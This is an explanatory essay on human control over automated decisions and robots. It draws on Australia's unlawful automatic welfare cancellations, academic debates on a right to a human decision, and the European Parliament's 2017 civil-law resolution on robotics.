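# Human control and reversibility in policy on robots and AI

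## What does it mean for people to control an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a machine makes, or settles in practice, about a person, a payment or a physical action. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and armed forces use systems that produce such decisions, and since the 2010s parliaments and advisory bodies have asked for limits on them. Four demands recur. People should keep the final decision, meaning the last choice before an action takes effect, with no further approval needed. The system should be transparent, so that the people concerned can learn that an organisation uses it, how it works and why it decided as it did. It should be traceable, with records that let someone reconstruct a decision afterwards. Its effects should be reversible, meaning that someone can undo them at a stated cost and within a stated time. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution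 on robotics made all four demands.

The words "or settles in practice" matter in that definition because a signature at the end is not enough to make a decision human. EU data protection law has special rules for decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on those rules, equates "solely" with the absence of meaningful human intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a process as equivalent to an automated one if an official accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody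 but frequently followed the score. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it ran by itself.

### One welfare payment in six stages

A case from Australia shows where each demand applies. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a set of rules, run largely by a computer system, that since 2018 has made unemployment payments conditional on tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, the agency Services Australia pays the benefits, and outsourced employment agencies set most of the tasks and record who misses them. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, describes the process. Each task missed without a valid reason can earn a demerit. A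 person with five demerits enters a "Penalty Zone", after two checks on whether they are capable of the tasks. In this zone, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. A third can end the payment, and the person then has to wait four weeks and apply again.

| Stage | What should happen | Demand that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | The employment agency records the missed task and the person's circumstances | Transparency: the person can learn what the agency wrote |
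| Recommendation | The person's place in the Penalty Zone points to a penalty, here cancellation | Transparency: the person can learn why the penalty is near |
| Decision | An official judges whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, since April 2022, whether cancellation is the right response | Human final decision |
| Execution | The computer system cancels the payment | None of its own: the human decision has to come before it |
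| Record | The agencies keep the facts, the reasons and the name of the decision-maker | Traceability |
| Correction | The agencies restore the payment and make good the loss | Reversibility |

The official must answer the second question because Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law. Until April 2022, the department's Secretary, its most senior official, had to reduce or cancel the payment of a person who persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a job seeker who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day, a failure that hardly justifies a month without income.

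Nobody changed the computer system, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official entered a finding of no reasonable excuse. One data entry served as the decision, its execution and its record, and nobody considered whether to cancel. In a second investigation, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024.

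In every one of these cases, the last choice a person made was about the excuse, but the law required a choice about the payment. To find out whether people hold the final decision, it helps to ask exactly what the last person decided and whether the action could still have turned out differently afterwards.

Transparency was weak at both the start and the end of the process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the background information from employment agencies was minimal and generic, and that job seekers did not always know what it contained. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of Services Australia's findings that a person could not meet the requirements rested on newly disclosed information, so the outcome often depended on how willing people were to describe their troubles to a stranger. The letters announcing penalties also explained too little.

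The failure of traceability is harder to see. The system stored the officials' findings and both agencies ran quality checks, but the checks did not flag the problem because both agencies believed automatic cancellation was lawful. Even a complete log of a program's steps may not reveal that a required step is missing, so someone has to compare the program with the statute. Outside lawyers did so in September 2023, while advising DEWR on a different matter.

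DEWR then chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment had an official used the discretion lawfully. No official had made that judgement at the time, so reviewers had to work out from the records, up to three years later, what the decision would have been. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged DEWR's approach unfair and unreasonable because people had to find old evidence for an error the agencies had made, and file a separate claim for losses such as borrowing costs.

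### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight is any arrangement by which people monitor, correct, overrule or stop a system. The usual division into three forms comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published on 8 April 2019. The European Commission set up the group, but it was independent (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). One of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy systems is human agency and oversight. An organisation can meet it through human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches, according to ERA Portal Austria's summary, *AI Ethics Guidelines*.

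With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to AI in military settings, gives the example of a pilot who uses a system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each step. In the welfare case, an official would answer both questions, about the excuse and about the penalty, and payments would continue until the official confirmed the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance to Australian agencies notes that the courts have not said clearly whether a person must exercise each discretion personally, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating any discretion.

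With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The computer might list the cancellations due on Friday, and an official could remove a name before then. How well this works depends on the interval between output and effect, which the EDPS describes as the critical window for preventing harm. The Australian program left no such interval, so an official watching the screen would have learned of a cancellation only after it had happened.

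In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. Cancelling a payment is high-risk because the people affected already live below the poverty line, according to the Ombudsman's comparison, and 24 per cent of those unlawfully cut off had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

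With a human in command, people can overrule the system and also decide whether, when and how an organisation uses it. People did exercise this control in Australia, but late. DEWR's Secretary paused the cancellations in July 2024, almost ten months after the lawyers' warning and about four months after draft legal advice had supported it. In a later statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the Secretary (Duggan, 2026) said any restart would depend on his being satisfied that the decision-making and the IT would comply with the law. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for people who do not re-engage within four weeks of being told to. Cancellations for persistent failures, the kind at issue in the 964 cases, remain on hold until early 2027.

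The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, claims that the resumed rules allow the system to cancel payments "without human oversight". Duggan had promised better guidance for decision-makers and extra safeguards for these cancellations, which suggests that people play some part in them. But he mentioned the government's commitment to human involvement only when discussing the penalties still on hold. His statement leaves unclear who, if anyone, approves a resumed cancellation before it takes effect.

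Some writers would drop the vocabulary of loops. DiNapoli (2026), writing about military AI in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea of a loop helped people discuss simple, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems have grown more complex. The welfare case suggests that the vocabulary can cause problems even in simple systems. Its process is highly linear, yet an official was in the loop for one question and outside it for the other. The three terms are still useful for describing an arrangement if one states which decision they refer to.

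### Approving, overruling, stopping and undoing

Human control can mean four different powers, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating them as one. Approving means giving consent that the action requires. Overruling means replacing the machine's result with a different one. Stopping means halting the system, or one type of decision, from then on. Undoing means removing effects that have already occurred. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups, addressed two of these powers in *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019). It wanted people to keep the freedom to decide differently from an AI system, which is a power to overrule. It also wanted workers trained to stop machines in an emergency, and called this the "emergency brake principle".

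The official at Services Australia could accept or reject an excuse but could not overrule the penalty. If someone missed a morning appointment and came in the afternoon, an official might find the excuse inadequate but the penalty excessive. The official had no way to enter that view, because the program offered only two options, accepting the excuse or cancelling the payment.

The official also could not stop the system for everyone. The Secretary could, but the July 2024 pause covered only one provision of the Act. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under a different provision, which the Secretary did not pause until 24 September. Letters warning people of cancellation were still going out in February 2025. The pauses did not return money to anyone, and DEWR did not write to the people it had cut off until June 2025, eleven months after the first pause.

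Services Australia had the power throughout to reverse a cancellation by reinstating the payment, and the 2022 amendment was partly meant to support its practice of doing so quickly when an official accepted an excuse soon after the cancellation. But reinstating one person's payment did not prevent the next unlawful cancellation, and back pay arrived after the rent was due. DEWR now also accepts claims for non-financial loss, and in October 2026 it began sending invitations in batches to those most likely to qualify.

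People may have the formal power to change an automated decision but be unable to use it in practice. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: the system gives the overseer a means to intervene, and the overseer has the relevant information, real authority to intervene, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's public employment service is an example of oversight without real authority. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory reject a notice, but management rewarded volume over accuracy.

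### Which texts bind whom

Demands for human control appear in documents with very different legal force. A resolution formally states a parliament's position but does not by itself create duties for companies or citizens. A voluntary code applies only to organisations that choose to follow it. In the EU, a directive requires member states to achieve a stated result through their own laws, while a regulation applies directly as law in every member state.

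The 2019 guidelines are voluntary. In an opinion that year, the European Economic and Social Committee asked the EU to identify which problems could be left to such codes and which needed legislation backed by supervision and penalties. It also regretted that the Commission had not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, system security and liability. Legal duties can also take years to carry out. The Act that changed "must" to "may" in 2022 also required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters including natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias in digital employment services. In late October 2026, DEWR was still considering public comments on a draft.

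## Why require that a human make the final decision?

European law has restricted purely automated decisions since 1978, when a French statute forbade courts to judge a person's conduct from an automated profile. A 1995 EU directive required member states to create a broader right against such decisions. The American law professor Aziz Huq found in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the directive's drafters left little record of their concerns.

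Many governments now endorse the idea, often in ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States as supporters, and describes three forms the right could take. People could contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, opt out so that a person decides instead, or exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. Contesting and opting out both require the affected person to know about the machine and ask for a human. A requirement that a human make every final decision goes further, because it applies even when nobody complains. Its supporters appeal to responsibility, dignity, unusual cases and democratic authority.

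### Responsibility

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who is responsible. The operating instructions describe how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows them can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

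Machines that learn after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement. Some office towers have lifts that adapt to traffic. Matthias imagines one that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could have predicted the failure. More careful engineering would not solve the problem, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concludes that a growing class of machine actions falls into a "responsibility gap", where nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

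In a footnote, Matthias rejects the seemingly simple solution of closing the gap by requiring a person to approve each action. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas without a senior pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if every clinic had such an expert, nobody would need the program.

In other cases a supervisor is present but cannot judge what the machine is doing. A radar-based flight control system uses information its operator lacks, and the computer controlling a nuclear power plant handles too many variables too quickly for a person to follow. Matthias's own test implies that people who approve decisions under these conditions do not control them, and that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for the results.

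Responsibility is therefore a good reason to require a human to make the final decision only when that person can learn the facts and could realistically decide otherwise. In other cases, it makes more sense to look at earlier choices. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling adaptive lifts without warning of the dangers. He also describes how a society can knowingly adopt a risky technology for its benefits, and how taxes and insurance spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

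Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer who led work on AI at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), was more confident that someone would always be answerable. She thought criminal liability for machines absurd and said that "there will always be a natural person to pursue", as Solal (2018) reported in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. In a position paper of January 2019, the EESC also opposed legal personality for robots, arguing that it would encourage carelessness among those who develop and use AI and make liability law less effective at preventing harm. A legislature can decide who has to pay for an accident whether or not a human approved the action, but whether that person also deserves blame is a separate question.

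### Dignity

A court or agency can wrong people by refusing to listen to them, even if listening would not have changed the result. On this view, when people could lose their liberty or income, the state owes them a hearing before someone who can understand their reasons.

American constitutional law contains a similar idea. Due process requires notice and some kind of hearing, and even Huq, who opposes a general right to a human decision, finds it arguably difficult to make sense of a hearing without a person who listens or reads. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, but not treat it as the determining factor in whether an offender could safely remain in the community under supervision. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that people who favour automation because human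 judgement is flawed overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people.

Huq doubts that "dignity" can justify requiring a human decision. He cites a survey that found five meanings of the word in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices, and he thinks the concept is useful only once a fuller theory defines it. He also questions whether human hearings are dignified in practice. Cary Coglianese, another American law professor, quotes him at length on this in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. In welfare and criminal cases, Huq writes, people may have to expose their flaws to a powerful stranger who ranks them quickly and may simply dislike them. An impersonal machine might hurt their self-respect less. Human officials often don't explain their decisions either, such as when police stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines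 to hear an appeal.

The Australian welfare case partly supports both sides. Many findings depended on what job seekers told an official, but having to confide in a stranger is the indignity Huq means.

His examples show that many human hearings are poor, but not that people lose nothing when no one hears them. Coglianese expects that the public may come to prefer automated government services in some areas. He notes that eBay customers who need its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return than those who never have a dispute. The eBay comparison is weak evidence for decisions about prison or welfare payments, where people have much more to lose than a buyer disputing a parcel.

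The dignity argument is also limited to cases where someone has reasons to give, so it doesn't apply to how a lift chooses its next floor. In those cases, it requires that a person listen to the reasons and have the power to act on them. An appeal can provide this just as well as a human final decision can, if the harm can be delayed until the appeal is heard.

### Unusual cases

A program can consider only the information it receives, and designers cannot foresee everything that might matter. Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check that collected data from the web wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

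Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix the answer in advance (a speed limit), and standards, which get their content when someone applies them to the facts (a duty to drive carefully). Huq compares the demand for a human decision to a standard. A program's engineers make many choices before it assesses a particular person, without knowing anything about that person. Someone who decides afterwards can notice what the engineers missed. Coglianese agrees with most of Huq's critique and writes that machines often make fewer mistakes than people, but he too makes an exception for one-of-a-kind circumstances.

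Unusual cases are not marked as such, so a reviewer who is free to correct the program in rare cases can also introduce mistakes in ordinary ones. Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 of them right. A reviewer then corrects 10 of the 50 mistakes but wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions, which adds 19 new mistakes. The total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 59. In this example, the reviewer improves the results only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 10 correct decisions, or about 1 per cent of them. Experiments are needed to show how often real reviewers achieve this.

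People can also catch unusual cases without reviewing every case. Catching the mistake about Taylor required only one person to investigate one result. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems in advance. Such a right directs human attention to the people who object. It misses those who don't know that anything went wrong, and it comes too late for anyone who loses their home while the appeal is pending. The case for a human decision before the action takes effect is stronger in those situations.

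### Democratic authority

Human control covers more than decisions in individual cases, because someone must first decide whether to use a machine at all. The EESC centred its position on that first decision in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an own-initiative opinion. Muller, from the committee's Workers' Group, was the rapporteur responsible for the text. The committee adopted it on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

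The opinion recommends a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times. Muller meant more than technical control, saying in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence* that people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". This includes whether they want a machine to provide care or make medical decisions, and whether they accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy.

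The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the full text of the opinion in Polish, argued that AI systems have no ethical values of their own, so people have to build values into them and into the settings where they operate. It described the people doing this as mostly young white men, whose cultural assumptions could enter the systems with or without their knowledge. The committee also rejected the idea that technology takes control of society by itself. It said governments, employers and unions can influence how AI develops at work, and urged them to make full use of that power. It concluded that the choice should not belong to businesses alone.

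None of this requires a human to make every final decision. The EESC asked for someone to determine which decisions AI may take, which it may not, and when human intervention is desirable or necessary. In the 2018 remarks that Solal reported, Muller said that people should decide where the risk is high, possibly with a machine's help, and that a machine may decide elsewhere if a human can explain its reasons. When the EU was preparing its AI Act, the EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence* went further and strongly recommended that the law reserve certain decisions for humans.

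The human-in-command principle is so broad that people can support it and still disagree about its consequences, including who should exercise control in a particular workplace. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) adopted its 2019 opinion on human-centric AI by 198 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. A later opinion on AI and workers passed by only 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. The EESC's employers opposed it and tabled a counter-opinion, but they also appealed to the human-in-command principle, which they thought would help European companies compete.

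The argument from democratic authority is the only one of the four that applies to every automated system, since someone always chooses to introduce the system. But it does not determine who should make the individual decisions. A parliament that votes, after a proper debate, to let a program award student grants exercises its authority as fully as one that reserves the job for officials.

### Better machines instead of human decisions

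People in command can also choose badly. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city stopped using it and went back to human decisions, and crews found defective pipes at a far lower rate. At a lower rate, crews dig up more sound pipes while households with defective ones wait longer.

Besides Flint, Huq's examples of public unease about machine decisions include arraignments, the hearings at which defendants first answer a charge. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes estimated that replacing judges' decisions with machine forecasts in domestic violence cases could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 to 10 per cent. If the estimate is right, a judge who insists on deciding without the forecast leaves more people exposed to violence. Huq notes, however, that critics dispute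 whether anyone can predict violence by individuals at all.

The argument for letting a machine decide when it performs better than a person is hard to reject where everyone agrees on what counts as success. The legal scholar Tim Wu told the Los Angeles Review of Books that patients have little reason to prefer a human doctor if an AI system diagnoses more accurately, and that the same applies to self-driving cars that have fewer accidents. He expects most of the legal system to resist full automation because success means something different there. Langford (2020) asks critics of automated public decisions to weigh the failures of machines against those of people.

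Huq also points out that no decision is made entirely by a machine, because people choose what the system should predict, select and repair its data, and keep it running. A right to "some human involvement" would therefore give people nothing they do not already have. To mean anything, the right must require human judgement at a particular moment, after the machine has classified a particular person. *The right to human decision* adds that growing numbers of hybrid human-AI decision-makers will make it harder to say which decisions are human.

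Supporters of the right then have to explain why the timing matters, and Huq thinks they cannot do so in general. Machines are usually more accurate. He doubts that human decisions are more transparent, because a judge's mind is no easier to inspect than a program. Bias in machines is a serious problem, but people are biased too, and machines often learn their biases from records of human decisions. Measures of fairness can also conflict. In bail decisions, equalising one common measure of wrongful "high-risk" labels between groups makes another unequal. Returning the decision to a judge does not resolve that conflict and may add errors.

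Instead, Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His term covers due process, privacy and equality as well as calibration in the statistical sense, which means that about 20 per cent of the people a tool places at 20 per cent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. He argues that when a tool is flawed, the state owes people a better tool rather than a human reviewer, who may be even less reliable. In practice, according to Coglianese, this means careful design, testing before use and repeated audits. He also suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision.

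Huq confines his proposal to decisions that the state makes about individuals, in large numbers and with enough past data to support predictions. This leaves out many questions that courts now settle at trial. He would not use a machine where no measurable outcome corresponds to what the decision is about, as when an employer has no good measure of job performance. He also excludes decisions that involve morally charged judgements.

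That last exception covers much of what supporters of human decisions want to protect. A program may forecast how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it cannot establish how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail before trial. Data also cannot settle whether a missed appointment deserves a month without income. The computer system in the Australian welfare case skipped that moral judgement, which even on Huq's terms a person should have made.

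A right to a well-calibrated machine is also hard for one person to use, because someone who loses a payment sees only their own result and poor calibration shows up across thousands of cases. Audits can detect it if auditors test for the right fault, which the Australian agencies failed to do.

### Applying the arguments to four decisions

None of the arguments justifies requiring a human to make every final decision, but several together can make a strong case for requiring it in some decisions. The table applies the arguments to four decisions discussed so far.

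| Decision | Case for a human final decision | What people should settle anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a lift to a floor | None: little is at stake in each trip, and no supervisor could keep up | Whether to install the system and who pays for its failures |
| Diagnosing cancer where no pathologist works | Weak: nobody present can judge the image better than the program | Whether to use the program, which errors to tolerate and how to recheck a positive result |
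| Releasing a defendant before trial | Strong for the moral question of how much risk is acceptable, weaker for the forecast | What the forecast should predict, who tests it and how a defendant can challenge it |
| Cancelling a welfare payment | Strong: an official can learn the facts, the person has reasons to give, and the loss takes effect at once | Whether to impose the penalty at all and how to restore payments after a mistake |

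The cancer program shows that a design choice can matter more than a human's final approval. According to Matthias, its developers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. A false alarm can cause a patient fear and expense, but a missed tumour may be fatal. Doctors, patient groups or health ministries can debate that trade-off before clinics use the program, whereas a nurse asked to approve each diagnosis can do little about it.

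These cases also show a weakness in Muller's proposal to let the level of risk determine who decides. A nuclear power plant is among the riskiest workplaces, yet Matthias uses it as an example of a system that no person can control in real time. High risk is a reason to give people the decision only if they have the time and knowledge to make it well. Otherwise, people have to exercise control earlier, by limiting what the machine may do or by refusing to build it.

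## What did the European Parliament propose in 2017?

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. It covers machines that act with some independence, such as surgical robots, care robots, drones and driverless cars. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and guides it through Parliament. Much of the resolution is about who should pay when a robot causes damage. The demands for human control appear among clauses on liability, jobs, data protection and medicine, and they differ in wording and legal force.

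In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on robots and civil law, and it described the content it wanted in an annex. Parliament cannot usually propose EU laws itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission must give its reasons if it declines.

### How members drafted the text

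Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in 2015. Delvaux's draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, followed on 31 May 2016. It covered the registration of smart robots, access to their source code and the disclosure of companies' use of robots and AI, according to Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots*. The final resolution kept registration and access to code but contains no disclosure duty for companies.

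Two studies accompanied Parliament's work on the resolution. *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) covers machines whose software senses and acts on the physical world. Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit managed that study and helped draw up the charter attached to the resolution. The French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans wrote the other study, *European civil law rules in robotics*, for the Legal Affairs Committee. She examined the draft resolution and advised against its most disputed idea, legal personality for robots.

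Members then proposed changes, some of which reached the final text. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file dated 26 October 2016, contains 132 amendments. In one, three liberal members, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed a new machine learning recital (an introductory clause that gives reasons for what follows), and Parliament adopted it word for word. In it, they welcomed the economic benefits but warned of challenges for non-discrimination, due process, transparency and "understandability" in decision-making.

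Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, proposed a recital about machines with the capacity to "think and make decisions independently". The final version replaced "think" with "be trained" but kept the reference to making decisions independently.

Therese Comodini Cachia and two colleagues from the centre-right European People's Party proposed an amendment to record a warning from researchers and innovators that it might be too early for a liability framework. Parliament left the warning out and declared that civil liability was the right place to start, but it accepted the three members' request for a definition of robots and AI that would not hinder innovation.

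The committee approved the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the press release reproduced in EACCNY's *Robots*. It tabled the report on 27 January, less than three weeks before the plenary vote.

### Control over decisions

Recital Q covers automated decisions in general, including those that don't involve a robot. Its premise is that algorithms influence the final decisions of businesses, internet users, officials and judges. Designers should therefore build safeguards and "the possibility of human control and verification" into the process. The computer system in the Australian welfare case would not have met this standard.

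Recital Q requires only that human control be possible. Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications, and staff can open any score, check the data and change the result. The bank satisfies the recital even if its staff never change anything.

Paragraph 3 is far more ambitious. Parliament considers it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The paragraph does not define control, so the phrase could mean approving each action, overruling the machine, stopping it or merely deciding to use it. Parliament also says that robots should complement human abilities and that children, elderly people and people with disabilities may become emotionally attached to them.

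Paragraph 33, on surgical robots, contains the clearest rule about who decides. Under the principle Parliament calls "supervised autonomy", a human surgeon always plans the treatment first and makes the final decision about carrying it out. Parliament also wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who use these robots, which helps ensure that they understand the machine.

Even here, a surgeon could make the final decision about an operation without deciding on each cut, by approving the plan and starting a robot that then makes hundreds of small movements. Paragraph 33 does not specify how closely the surgeon must watch afterwards, or what the robot should do if the patient's condition differs from the plan.

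### Reasons, recorders and registers

Paragraph 12 contains three demands about transparency. It should always be possible to give the rationale for a decision made with the help of AI if that decision can substantially affect someone's life. It should always be possible to reduce the system's computations to a form that people can understand. Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to their decisions.

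A recording of a robot's behaviour may not explain it. After a care robot drops a patient, its black box might hold the sensor readings, the force in each joint and the output of a learned model that classified the grip as secure. Engineers could replay the event from this data and still be unable to explain why the model was wrong. The charter is more cautious, and calls on designers to provide tracing tools that help to explain a robot's behaviour, "even if limited", at different levels for experts, operators and users.

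Parliament also wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, with the Commission setting criteria for which types to include. The register's first purpose, according to the annex, is traceability. An injured person can use a robot's entry to find the people responsible for it, somewhat like a number plate. The entry does not show what the robot did, so the register complements the black box.

Neither the register nor the black box would cover software without a body, because Parliament's definition of a smart robot includes "at least a minor physical support". A program that scores job applicants or cancels welfare payments would therefore need neither. Only the demands for a rationale and for understandable computations would apply to it, so Parliament asked for less detailed records from software that can take away someone's income than from robots that can knock someone over.

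### Undoing and stopping

The annexed Charter on Robotics contains a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and model "licences" for designers and users. The code for engineers calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability". It describes a reversibility model, an idea from a 2007 robotics paper, which a robot would use to identify which of its actions it can reverse and how. Users could then undo the last action or a series of actions and return to the "good" stage of their work.

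The licence for designers goes further and bars engineers from deploying a robot without safeguarding "the safety, efficacy and reversibility" of its operation. Read literally, this rule would exclude the surgical robots that the resolution welcomes elsewhere, because no program can undo an incision. The code is easier to apply because a reversibility model can mark an action as irreversible, so a surgeon would know which steps need the most care.

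Designers should also include obvious "kill switches", as long as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. That qualification matters for devices inside the body, since a switch that protects people beside an industrial robot could kill someone with a heart implant. Paragraph 39 warns that someone might hack an implanted system, switch it off or wipe its memory, which could endanger the patient's life.

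Under the licence, designers should also make sure that people can reconstruct and trace a robot's decision-making steps, so that the data stored in its black box is usable. They should obtain a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

### Which parts would have become law?

| Provision | Where it stands | Intended force |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility of human control and verification | Recital Q | None of its own; it gives a reason for acting |
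| Control "at all times", reasons for decisions and black box, surgeon's final decision | Paragraphs 3, 12 and 33 | Parliament's stated position, missing from the specific recommendations for the directive |
| Register of advanced robots | Paragraph 2 and annex | Part of the requested directive |
| Access to source code, input data and construction details | Annex | Part of the requested directive |
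| Reversibility | Engineers' code in the charter | Voluntary |
| Kill switches and reconstruction of decisions | Designers' licence in the charter | Model text, with no authority to issue or withdraw the licence |

The directive Parliament requested was mainly about compensation. Producers would insure their robots, and a fund would pay victims where no insurance existed. After an accident, investigators could get the robot's code and data. If only the specific recommendations had become law, nobody would have had to leave the final decision to a person or build robots that could be stopped.

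Parliament asked the Commission to take the charter's principles into account when proposing laws on robotics. This could lead indirectly to stronger rules, but the Commission was free to decide which principles to make binding. The engineers' code is voluntary by its own terms, and under the charter it should complement legislation rather than replace it.

Parliament's view that ordinary liability rules would fail for robots that make autonomous decisions helps explain why it chose a compensation law. It was responding to the problem that Matthias called the responsibility gap. Paragraph 56 partly answers that problem by proposing that responsibility depend on the instructions a robot received and its degree of autonomy, so that the longer a robot is trained, the more responsible its trainer is. This places responsibility on people who acted well before an accident, even if no one could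 have intervened when it happened.

### How members voted

The plenary vote on the whole resolution was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the Polish edition of the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported the same figures. The Parliament's online summary of the resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics*, wrongly gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

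The figure of 451 comes from a vote on a single word in Recital AD, which notes that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be held "strictly" liable for a robot's acts, meaning liable without proof of fault. The liberal group asked for a separate vote on "strictly", and members kept it by 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The correction makes the resolution's support look much narrower. A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who are absent or abstain. With 751 seats, that meant at least 376 votes, so the resolution passed with 20 more than it needed. Of the 123 members who voted against, 43 were liberals, 29 belonged to the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom group and 23 to the left-wing GUE/NGL group. Conservatives from the ECR group accounted for 49 of the 85 abstentions.

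Few of the recorded disputes were about human control. Members voted separately on the words in paragraph 3 against robots "replacing" human capabilities, and kept them by 550 to 78, with 5 abstentions. The rest of the paragraph, which includes the promise of control at all times, passed without a recorded count. The minutes also list a separate vote on a recital Q, which is now recital P, on the possibility that AI might surpass human intellect. Its letter changed because members deleted another recital that day. The present recital Q passed without a vote of its own.

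On jobs, members voted 328 to 286 to reject a call for a debate on new employment models that mentioned a possible basic income. After the vote, Delvaux said she was pleased that Parliament had adopted her report but disappointed that what she called a right-wing coalition of liberals, the European People's Party and conservatives had refused to consider possible harm to the job market (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017).

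### The dispute over electronic persons

The most controversial passage, point (f) of paragraph 59, raised the idea of a special legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament asked the Commission only to explore this status in an impact assessment, as one of six options that also included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and limited liability for people who pay into them.

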